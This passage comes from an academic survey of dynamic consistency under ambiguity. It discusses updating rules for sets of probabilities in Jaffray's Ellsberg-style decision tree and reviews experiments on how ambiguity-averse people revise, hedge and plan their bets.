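Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that an agent who updates like this lets irrelevant past costs affect her choices. In their example, with the colours renamed and the prizes scaled up, she can pay a fee to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 100. Either way, she then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, she bets on red or black for a prize of 100.

| Strategy | Value with a fee of 30 | Value with a fee of 40 |
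|---|---|---|
| Pay, then bet on black | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Pay, then bet on red | 3.3 | −6.7 |
| Do not pay, then bet on red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Do not pay, then bet on black | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on black if the fee is 30, but to keep the money and bet on red if it is 40. So if the agent sticks to her plan, her second choice changes when the fee passes 33.3. Yet in both cases she knows only that the ball is not yellow, and paying the fee lowers the payoffs of both remaining bets by the same amount.

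Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, she keeps only urns with at least 30 black balls if she paid, and only urns with at most 30 if she did not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein calculate a lower limit of 15 black balls after she pays, which would be enough if she had to choose one of the two bets outright. But Hanany and Klibanoff also let her randomise. Choosing between red and black with a fair coin would give her exactly a 1/2 chance of winning, so the bet on black has to match that chance.

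Al-Najjar and Weinstein think updating should be *fact-based*, meaning it depends only on what the agent has learned. They ask why yellow should still affect her decision once she has ruled it out. They also consider the rule circular. People usually update their beliefs to decide what to do, but this agent has to know her best plan before she can update.

Hanany and Klibanoff only partly answer the charge of circularity. They construct a rule whose result does not depend on which of several equally good plans the agent chose, but she still has to identify the best plans first. The rule can also force her to discard much of her range of beliefs. In one of their examples, two plans are equally good, and a rule suited to either one alone would leave her with a wide range of beliefs, but the rule that works for both leaves her with a single probability.

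Siniscalchi does not find the sunk-cost example especially compelling. The fee affects the second choice only by determining which plan is best. The same difference appears without a fee, between a tree in which yellow pays 100 and one in which it pays nothing. He also points out that the approach is meant to make later preferences depend on context, so critics who object to this prefer a different kind of model but have not shown a contradiction.

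He shares some of their doubts, however, and offers a different example. In a slight variant of it, the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 31 black ones, and the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If yellow would have paid 100, her best plan was to bet on black, and the rule leaves her considering only two compositions, with 30 or 31 black balls. If yellow would have paid nothing, her best plan was to bet on red, and she still considers every composition from 0 to 30 black balls. The same information removes almost all the ambiguity in one tree and leaves much of it in the other. Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity is supposed to reflect the quality of a person's information, which is the same in both trees.

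He adds that this problem is specific to ambiguity. An agent who assigns a single probability to every event but does not maximise expected utility can let past branches affect her preferences without changing her view of which events are more likely.

His objection is even stronger in Jaffray's tree, where the agent learns nothing about the urn. A defender could reply that the smaller set of probabilities represents only her preferences, not the evidence, and Hanany and Klibanoff do note that their agent behaves as a resolute agent would. But if the set represents only her willingness to follow the plan, it gives her no reason to follow it.

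### Rectangular sets of beliefs

Epstein and Schneider's agent updates every probability in her set by Bayes' rule, but the set must be *rectangular*. A rectangular set contains every combination of her beliefs about what she will learn and her beliefs about how likely each outcome is once she has learned it.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, show how to enlarge a set to make it rectangular. Suppose the agent will learn which one of E₁, …, Eₙ is true. She takes any probabilities P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ from her original set C and forms

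Q(A) = P₀(E₁) × P₁(A | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₙ) × Pₙ(A | Eₙ).

She constructs Q by taking the probability of each piece of news from P₀ and her beliefs after that news from a member of C. She can use a different member for each piece of news. The enlarged set contains every Q she can construct this way.

With such a set, the worst belief after one piece of news does not limit which belief can be worst after another. The agent can therefore find the lowest expected utility after each piece of news separately, then average these values using the probabilities of the news that give the lowest total. Improving what she does after one piece of news never lowers the value of the whole plan, so her later preferences agree with her initial ones.

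In Jaffray's tree, every original probability gives heads a chance of 1/2. The enlarged set lets the urn hold k black balls if the coin lands heads and a different number, m, if it lands tails. The chance of winning the matching bet becomes

1/2 × k/90 + 1/2 × (60 − m)/90 = 1/3 + (k − m)/180.

In the original set, k and m were always equal, so they cancelled out. Now the chance ranges from 0, when k = 0 and m = 60, to 2/3. Down is worth only 1 and the matching plan only 2, so the agent moves Up and bets on red, as she planned. She avoids a dominated strategy without acting against a preference or ignoring any composition of the urn.

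She also still makes Ellsberg's choices, because her chance of drawing black, (k + m)/180, ranges from 0 to 2/3 as before, and her chance of drawing red is still exactly 1/3.

But she would now exchange the matching bet, which has a known 1/3 chance of winning 100, for any positive sum. Its chance could differ from 1/3 only if the urn's contents depended on the coin, and she knows they do not. So she is considering possibilities that her evidence rules out, unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, who ignores possibilities that her evidence leaves open.

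Bastianello and colleagues interpret the probabilities as experts' opinions. One policy is clearly better than another if all the experts prefer it, and otherwise the decision-maker compares the policies by the most pessimistic expert's assessment of each. To avoid later regret, Bastianello and colleagues enlarge the panel of experts. The new panel must include all the original experts, agree with them about how likely each piece of news is, and, after the news arrives, rank policies as the original panel does. The largest panel that meets these conditions is the rectangular one. In Jaffray's tree, this means adding experts who think the coin is related to the urn, although none of the original experts did.

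Choquet agents face a similar restriction. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey showed in 2005 that, for convex capacities and news arriving in a fixed order, dynamic consistency requires the capacity to be additive over the possible pieces of news. In Jaffray's tree, let M be the event that the matching bet wins, and let ν(heads) = ν(tails) = 1/2. Convexity implies

- ν(M or heads) + ν(M and heads) ≥ ν(M) + ν(heads);
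- 1 + ν(M and tails) ≥ ν(M or heads) + ν(tails).

Adding the two inequalities gives ν(M) ≤ ν(M and heads) + ν(M and tails). Both terms on the right are 0 for the very cautious agent, so the matching bet must also have capacity 0. A Choquet agent with a convex capacity and a fair coin therefore never moves Down in this tree. The natural capacity used earlier, which assigns 1/3 to M, is not convex.

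For capacities that need not be convex, Dominiak and Lefort (2011) state the condition that the capacity of any event must equal the sum of the capacities of its parts under each piece of news. The natural capacity fails this test for M, which has capacity 1/3 although its two parts each have capacity 0.

### When the news is about the urn

Rectangular beliefs preserve Ellsberg's choices in the coin tree because the coin is independent of the ball. They do not preserve those choices if the agent instead first learns whether the ball is yellow. Bastianello and colleagues work through this case with the 90-ball urn. In the original set of beliefs, the chance of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance of red given that the ball is not yellow. In the enlarged set, these two chances vary independently.

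| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The agent still prefers red to black, but she now prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, which reverses the second Ellsberg choice. Her new set allows the chance of red to be as low as 1/9 or as high as 1, even though she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. As a result, she also prefers a bet on the 30 red balls to a bet on the other 60.

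Bastianello and colleagues accept these reversals as a response to the greater ambiguity that the staged news creates. They contrast their view with that of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who think dynamic consistency is compelling only when ambiguity does not affect the comparison. On that view, the agent can prefer black-or-yellow at the start and change her mind later.

A Choquet agent cannot make both of Ellsberg's choices consistently in this tree either. If her capacity is additive across "yellow" and "not yellow", adding yellow raises the capacities of red and black by the same amount. So if she prefers red to black, she must also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow.

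Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that the original set of beliefs is already rectangular if the agent will learn only whether the ball is red, because the chance of red is known. It is not rectangular if she will learn whether the ball is yellow, or whether it is black. They object that a theory of rational choice should specify how to use any information she receives, not only information for which her set of beliefs is rectangular.

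Games raise a further problem, because one set of beliefs may have to suit several players. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, begin with a game in which the first player can end the game or play L or R. After L or R, the second player chooses M or N without knowing which was played. She is almost sure that the first player chooses R, but allows a probability of up to ε for the other moves.

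| Second player's choice | Payoff after L | Payoff after R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 101 |
| N | 101 | 100 |

If the first player ends the game, the second player gets −1. Before play begins, that is her worst case, so she plans to choose M, which gives her slightly more than N after R. Once she knows that the game has continued, her worst case for M is L. If ε is above 1/102, she now wants to choose M with a probability of only 1/102.

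Making her beliefs rectangular removes the conflict. But Aryal and Stauber add a third player who receives different information. If the second and third players must have the same beliefs about the first, and the third treats the other two's moves as independent, beliefs that are rectangular for the second player need not be rectangular for the third. They conclude that analysts must allow players to hold inconsistent beliefs, restrict the games they study, or assume sophisticated choice.

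### Which news the agent expects

Brian Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* justifies rectangular beliefs differently, on the grounds that consistency should concern only the situations the agent herself expects.

Hill's example is an investor who is awaiting the results of a drug trial and whose information has the same structure as Ellsberg's urn. In terms of the urn, suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she will hear nothing before she bets. She puts the chance of hearing that the ball is yellow between 1/12 and 1/6, and otherwise expects to hear that it is not yellow. At the start, she values the bet on red at 27.8 and the bet on black at 0, and she values black-or-yellow at 52.8 and red-or-yellow at 38.9, so she makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

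If yellow pays 100 and she hears that the ball is not yellow, she prefers red. If she hears nothing, she still prefers black-or-yellow. Hill's condition only requires her to prefer one bet to another at the start when she expects to find it at least as good in every situation she envisages, and better in at least one. Her preferences differ between these two situations, so her initial preference is consistent with both. She also has no reason to pay for commitment, because waiting and choosing by her later preferences is worth 61.1 to her, while a binding bet on black-or-yellow is worth 52.8.

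Hill also proves that if she satisfies this condition and is sure that she will learn exactly which of E₁, …, Eₙ is true, her beliefs must be rectangular for that news. If her beliefs are not rectangular, an analyst should therefore ask whether she expects to face the tree in the model.

This defence is much less helpful when the rules specify the coin toss in advance, as in Jaffray's tree. The agent then knows what information she will get if she moves Up, so under Hill's condition her beliefs after that move must be rectangular. Betting on red is then worth 33.3, and the matching plan is worth only 2.

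What she should believe after moving Down depends on whether she will see the coin there too. Hill allows beliefs to depend on a decision to obtain information, much as the probability of damage may depend on whether someone has bought insurance. If she will not see the coin after moving Down, she can keep her original beliefs there and value Down at 34.3. She then moves Down, although the matching plan would still pay 1 more in every state. If she expects to see the coin after moving Down, her beliefs there must be rectangular as well, even though she has nothing left to decide after the toss. Down is then worth only 1, so she moves Up.

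Hill argues that an agent who satisfies his condition will refuse free information only if it has an opportunity cost, meaning that it replaces other information she expected to receive. Information never has a negative value if her set of probabilities after choosing to learn must lie within her set after declining. In Jaffray's tree, a rectangular set meets this requirement only if it contains a single composition of the urn. With two or more, it would also have to include cases in which the composition varies with the coin, and these are not in her original set. She would therefore have to become certain of the urn's contents just by moving Up. The opportunity cost does not explain why she moves Down either, because seeing the coin does not deprive her of any other information about the urn.

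## What people do in staged Ellsberg experiments

Apparently nobody has yet run Jaffray's tree as an experiment, but researchers have tested parts of it. They have asked whether ambiguity-averse people change their bets after learning something, whether they hedge with a coin, whether they give up money to bet without information, and whether they foresee their own later choices. When such people cannot keep both separability and dynamic consistency, most keep separability, as Jaffray's agent does. It is much less clear whether they also plan ahead as she does.

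### Learning that the ball is not yellow

In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) used an urn of 30 balls. With the colours renamed to match Ellsberg's urn, 10 were red and 20 were black or yellow in unknown proportion. Their 90 subjects in Mannheim first made Ellsberg's two choices, then made them again supposing they had learned that the ball was not yellow. Every winning bet paid €4.

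Once yellow is ruled out, a separable subject gives the same answer to both questions, while a dynamically consistent subject repeats her original answers. A subject who made the usual Ellsberg choices can't do both, because her original answers to the two questions differed.

The researchers excluded the six subjects who reported no strength of preference for at least one of their choices. The other 84 divided as follows.

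| Properties satisfied | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity neutral | Ambiguity seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Separability only | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects, 76% satisfied separability and 13% satisfied dynamic consistency. A subject answering at random would satisfy separability half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time, so the design makes separability easier to satisfy. This does not explain the result, because the ambiguity-averse subjects were dynamically consistent less often than random answers would be. Of the 35 who satisfied only separability, 29 bet on red after the news, as an agent would if she updated each of her probabilities by Bayes' rule. The other 6 bet on black, as the Dempster–Shafer rule implies.

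Jaffray co-wrote an earlier study of this kind, published in 2000 with Michèle Cohen, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. As Dominiak and colleagues describe it, unpaid subjects answered three of the same four questions, and Bayesian updating of every probability again fitted better than the Dempster–Shafer rule. The study left out the choice between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow after the news, so a bet on red after the news could have come from a separable subject or from a consistent one who had preferred red to black all along. The researchers assumed separability without testing it.

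Dominiak and colleagues' subjects only imagined receiving the news, and each question had its own draw, so no subject made a plan and then had the chance to abandon it.

### A signal that removes the hedge

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, ran an experiment closer to Jaffray's tree. They used a bag of 200 numbered cards, each red, black (blue in the original) or yellow. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and 67 were black or yellow in unknown proportion. The 100 even cards had exactly the same mix. The 157 subjects, in Rotterdam, bet on the colour of a drawn card for a prize of €10. They first chose a colour for each case, odd and even. They then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again.

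Odd and even correspond to heads and tails. A subject can hedge with a matching bet, on black if the card is odd and yellow if it is even. The matching bet wins on 67 of the 200 cards whatever the mix, while betting on red in both cases wins on 66. Its chance of winning is half a percentage point higher, which is worth 5 cents on average and serves the same purpose as Jaffray's bonus. Once a subject knows that the card is odd, however, red still has a known 33% chance of winning, while the chance for black is unknown.

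Of the 51 subjects whose choices with a separate bag showed ambiguity aversion, 22 chose a hedge. After the signal, 17 of these 22 switched to red and only 4 kept to their plan. Among the 20 or so ambiguity-neutral subjects who chose a hedge, only 2 switched to red. This is the most direct evidence that people change their minds as Jaffray's argument requires, though it comes from very few people.

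Among all 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 74% satisfied separability and 53% satisfied dynamic consistency. The consistency figure is misleadingly high because it includes 18 subjects who chose red both before and after the signal, even though they had passed over a hedge with a better chance of winning. If those 18 are not counted as consistent, the figure falls to 18%, close to Dominiak and colleagues' result.

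About a fifth of the ambiguity-neutral subjects violated separability, and about a fifth violated dynamic consistency. The ambiguity-averse subjects violated separability only slightly more often, at 26%, but violated dynamic consistency more than twice as often, at 47%. Ambiguity aversion therefore seems to be associated with changing one's plan rather than with erratic choice in general.

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that theories meant to describe behaviour should give up dynamic consistency. Their conclusion does not show that people are right to violate it. Similarly, over a quarter of all subjects turned down the better hedge for red in both cases, but that is not a reason to turn it down.

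The experiment also leaves out the part of Jaffray's tree that leads to the loss. The subjects did not know they would choose again, so they had no reason to anticipate changing their minds, and they were not offered a binding bet like Down. The test of separability also compares choices from two bags that different people had filled, so a subject with different guesses about the two bags could fail it without violating separability.

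Each subject was paid for only one decision, chosen at random, which may itself provide a hedge. For someone who bets on black in one decision and on yellow in another, the random selection works like Raiffa's coin toss. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimated that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects in their experiment treated their decisions as a single problem in this way. Experiments that pay for one random decision may therefore classify some ambiguity-averse people as ambiguity-neutral.

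Even so, many people are not ambiguity averse. In Rotterdam, only about a third of subjects were. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the chances were unknown as when they were known. They also found that individuals differed widely, and that rival theories had more scope to explain choices when the chances were unknown.

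### Choosing a dominated bet in a single step

Jaffray's agent wants the matching bet at the start. In experiments, many people who make Ellsberg's choices do not take a hedge even when they can commit to it.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024), 364 students in Santa Barbara each made one bet for a $10 prize. They could bet on an urn with a known 49% chance of winning, or on either colour in an urn with two colours in unknown proportion. Some students could also let a coin toss choose the colour for them. This binding version of Raiffa's hedge has exactly a 50% chance of winning.

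Some students first watched short videos about the same bet. In one, the narrator started with the urn and explained that whichever colour comes up, the coin has a 50% chance of matching it. In the other, the narrator started with the coin and explained that whichever way it lands, the chance of winning is unknown. Students without the coin option heard about a coin they could imagine tossing. The table shows the share who bet on the urn with the known 49% chance.

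| Videos | No coin option | Binding coin option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| Starting with the ball | 27% | 29% |
| Starting with the coin | Not tried | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

Without a video, offering the coin made little difference. After both videos, many more students bet on the known urn when they could only imagine a coin than when they could commit to a real one. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that many students had not understood the hedge, and that people who do understand it would want a way to commit. Jaffray's agent would too, because she values the matching bet but would not carry it out by herself.

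The evidence for this is tentative. Kuzmics and colleagues decided to compare 58% with 23% only after seeing the data. Taken separately, neither the rise from 45% nor the fall from 37% was significant at the 5% level. The students also did not have to pay for the binding coin, so their choices do not show that they would accept a sure loss to get it.

The videos were also meant to test whether people stand by their choices after reflection, much as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality. After hearing both arguments, many students still preferred the known urn when no binding hedge was available. But they did not see a decision tree in which this preference would cost them money, and critics such as Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect people to give it up in such a tree.

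Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, gave 27 students in St Louis a way to hedge without a coin. The students could bet, again for $10, on an urn with a known 49% chance of winning or on either colour in an urn of green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Before the bet, each student would draw two balls from the unknown urn, putting each one back. Students had to choose in advance which bet they wanted after each of the four possible results.

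The two mixed results work like a fair coin. If a share x of the balls is green, the chance of green then yellow is x(1 − x), and so is the chance of yellow then green. Suppose a student bets on green after one mixed result and on yellow after the other. Given that the result is mixed, the chance of winning is

½x + ½(1 − x) = ½,

whatever the value of x. Betting on the known urn after both mixed results wins only 49% of the time. Yet 17 of the 27 students chose to do this, and one more chose another dominated plan. Here "dominated" means that some other plan has a better chance of winning for every composition of the urn, except perhaps one with balls of a single colour. It does not mean that the other plan pays more in every state.

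These students chose the whole plan at once, so they cannot have been guarding against a later change of mind. An ambiguity-averse agent of the kind Jaffray describes would have hedged. Of the 17 students, 15 said they would also have bet on the known urn if there had been no preliminary draws, which suggests that they were avoiding unknown chances without looking at the plan as a whole. But the sample is small, and the problem is hard to think through. The mistake also cost little, since hedging after the mixed results would have raised the overall chance of winning by only 0.02x(1 − x), which is at most half a percentage point, worth 5 cents.

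### Giving up money to bet without information

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, asked 115 subjects in Heidelberg to bet on two urns with the same description. Each urn held 5 green balls marked 1, 5 blue balls marked 2, and 11 others, each either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. A bet that the number drawn will be 3 or 4 has a known 11/21 chance of winning. But if the bettor knows that the ball is green, only a 3 can win, and the number of 3s is unknown, so the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 11/16.

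For the first urn, subjects chose between this bet and one on 1 or 2 without knowing the ball's colour. A win paid €10 and a loss €4. For the second urn, they knew the colour, and both payoffs were €0.50 higher. They then chose which of their two bets to keep. Of the 115 subjects, 71 kept the bet on the first urn, including 30 of the 39 who were ambiguity averse.

A very cautious maxmin agent would do the same. She values her bet on the first urn at €7.14. On the second urn, she fears that none of the uncertain balls has the colour she has seen and the number she needs, so she switches to betting on 1 or 2. That bet is worth only €6.38 to her, despite the extra €0.50.

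Few subjects seem to have followed this reasoning in full. Of the 71 who gave up the €0.50, 43 had bet on the same numbers in both urns, so they had not changed their minds about what to bet on. Of the 68 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 37 also gave it up, although the information should not have harmed them. Ambiguity aversion made the choice more common but cannot fully explain it.

Strictly speaking, subjects also did not refuse information, since the experimenters had announced the second ball's colour before anyone chose. Subjects compared a known chance in one draw with an unknown chance in another, much as in Ellsberg's original question. Because the draws were separate, the bet they gave up did not pay more in every state.

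In their later journal article, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (2023), Pasichnichenko and Kops report that information can have negative value when it makes hedging impossible. They add that neither a wish to avoid complexity nor information of uncertain reliability could produce these results.

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, studied unreliable information directly. Their subjects at Princeton valued a $20 bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then named a colour, but whether it named the right one depended on a draw from a bag of unknown composition. This is much like White's painted coin. If an agent updates each probability by Bayes' rule, her known chance of 1/2 should dilate whichever colour the computer names.

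Shishkin and Ortoleva analysed the answers of 89 subjects, 35 of whom were ambiguity averse. Most of these 35 (57%) valued the bet the same after the message as before, and only 31% valued it less. About half put no value on receiving the message, while 37% would rather not have received it. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may ignore information that can only make them worse off, or may update in the consistent way that Hanany and Klibanoff propose.

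These results may not carry over to Jaffray's tree. A subject can ignore the computer's message and still think of the bet as a draw from a half-and-half urn, but Jaffray's agent cannot ignore the coin so easily because it determines whether she can bet on black or on yellow.

### Whether people foresee their later choices

Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, tried to identify how people plan. In each of 60 problems, 58 subjects divided tokens among three colours of ball. A transparent machine kept the balls moving, so subjects could see them but hardly count them. Subjects then learned that one colour had not come up, lost the tokens they had placed on it, and could divide the rest again. One of the 60 problems counted for payment.

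A resolute subject does not move her remaining tokens after the news, while naive and sophisticated subjects may. In one of Georgalos's worked examples, a naive ambiguity-averse subject divides her tokens more evenly after the news, while a sophisticated one starts with a more even division and later moves tokens towards the more likely colour.

Georgalos fitted a model of each type to every subject's choices. About half the subjects behaved like expected-utility maximisers. Most of the others were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute.

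This is the best evidence that people plan ahead as Jaffray's agent does, but it is indirect. The classification depends on the formulas that Georgalos assumed for utility, ambiguity and updating. The information subjects received came from simulated draws, and they could not pay to make a binding choice. The resolute group would also include anyone who updated her beliefs to fit her plan, since her choices would look the same as a resolute subject's.

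In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues used two successive allocations of money to sort people into the same four types. They report that a significant proportion were not dynamically inconsistent, but that group includes sophisticated subjects as well as resolute ones and expected-utility maximisers. In Jaffray's tree, a resolute agent moves Up but a sophisticated one moves Down. Caferra and colleagues also found that naive behaviour was slightly more common when subjects received no payment for their choices.

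To test Jaffray's tree, an experimenter would have to tell subjects about the choice that follows the toss and offer them Down as an alternative. A subject who moves Down might have overlooked the matching plan, as many subjects overlook hedges, so the experimenter could also ask her to choose among all five strategies in one binding step. If she picked the matching plan there but moved Down in the tree, she would be behaving like Jaffray's sophisticated agent.
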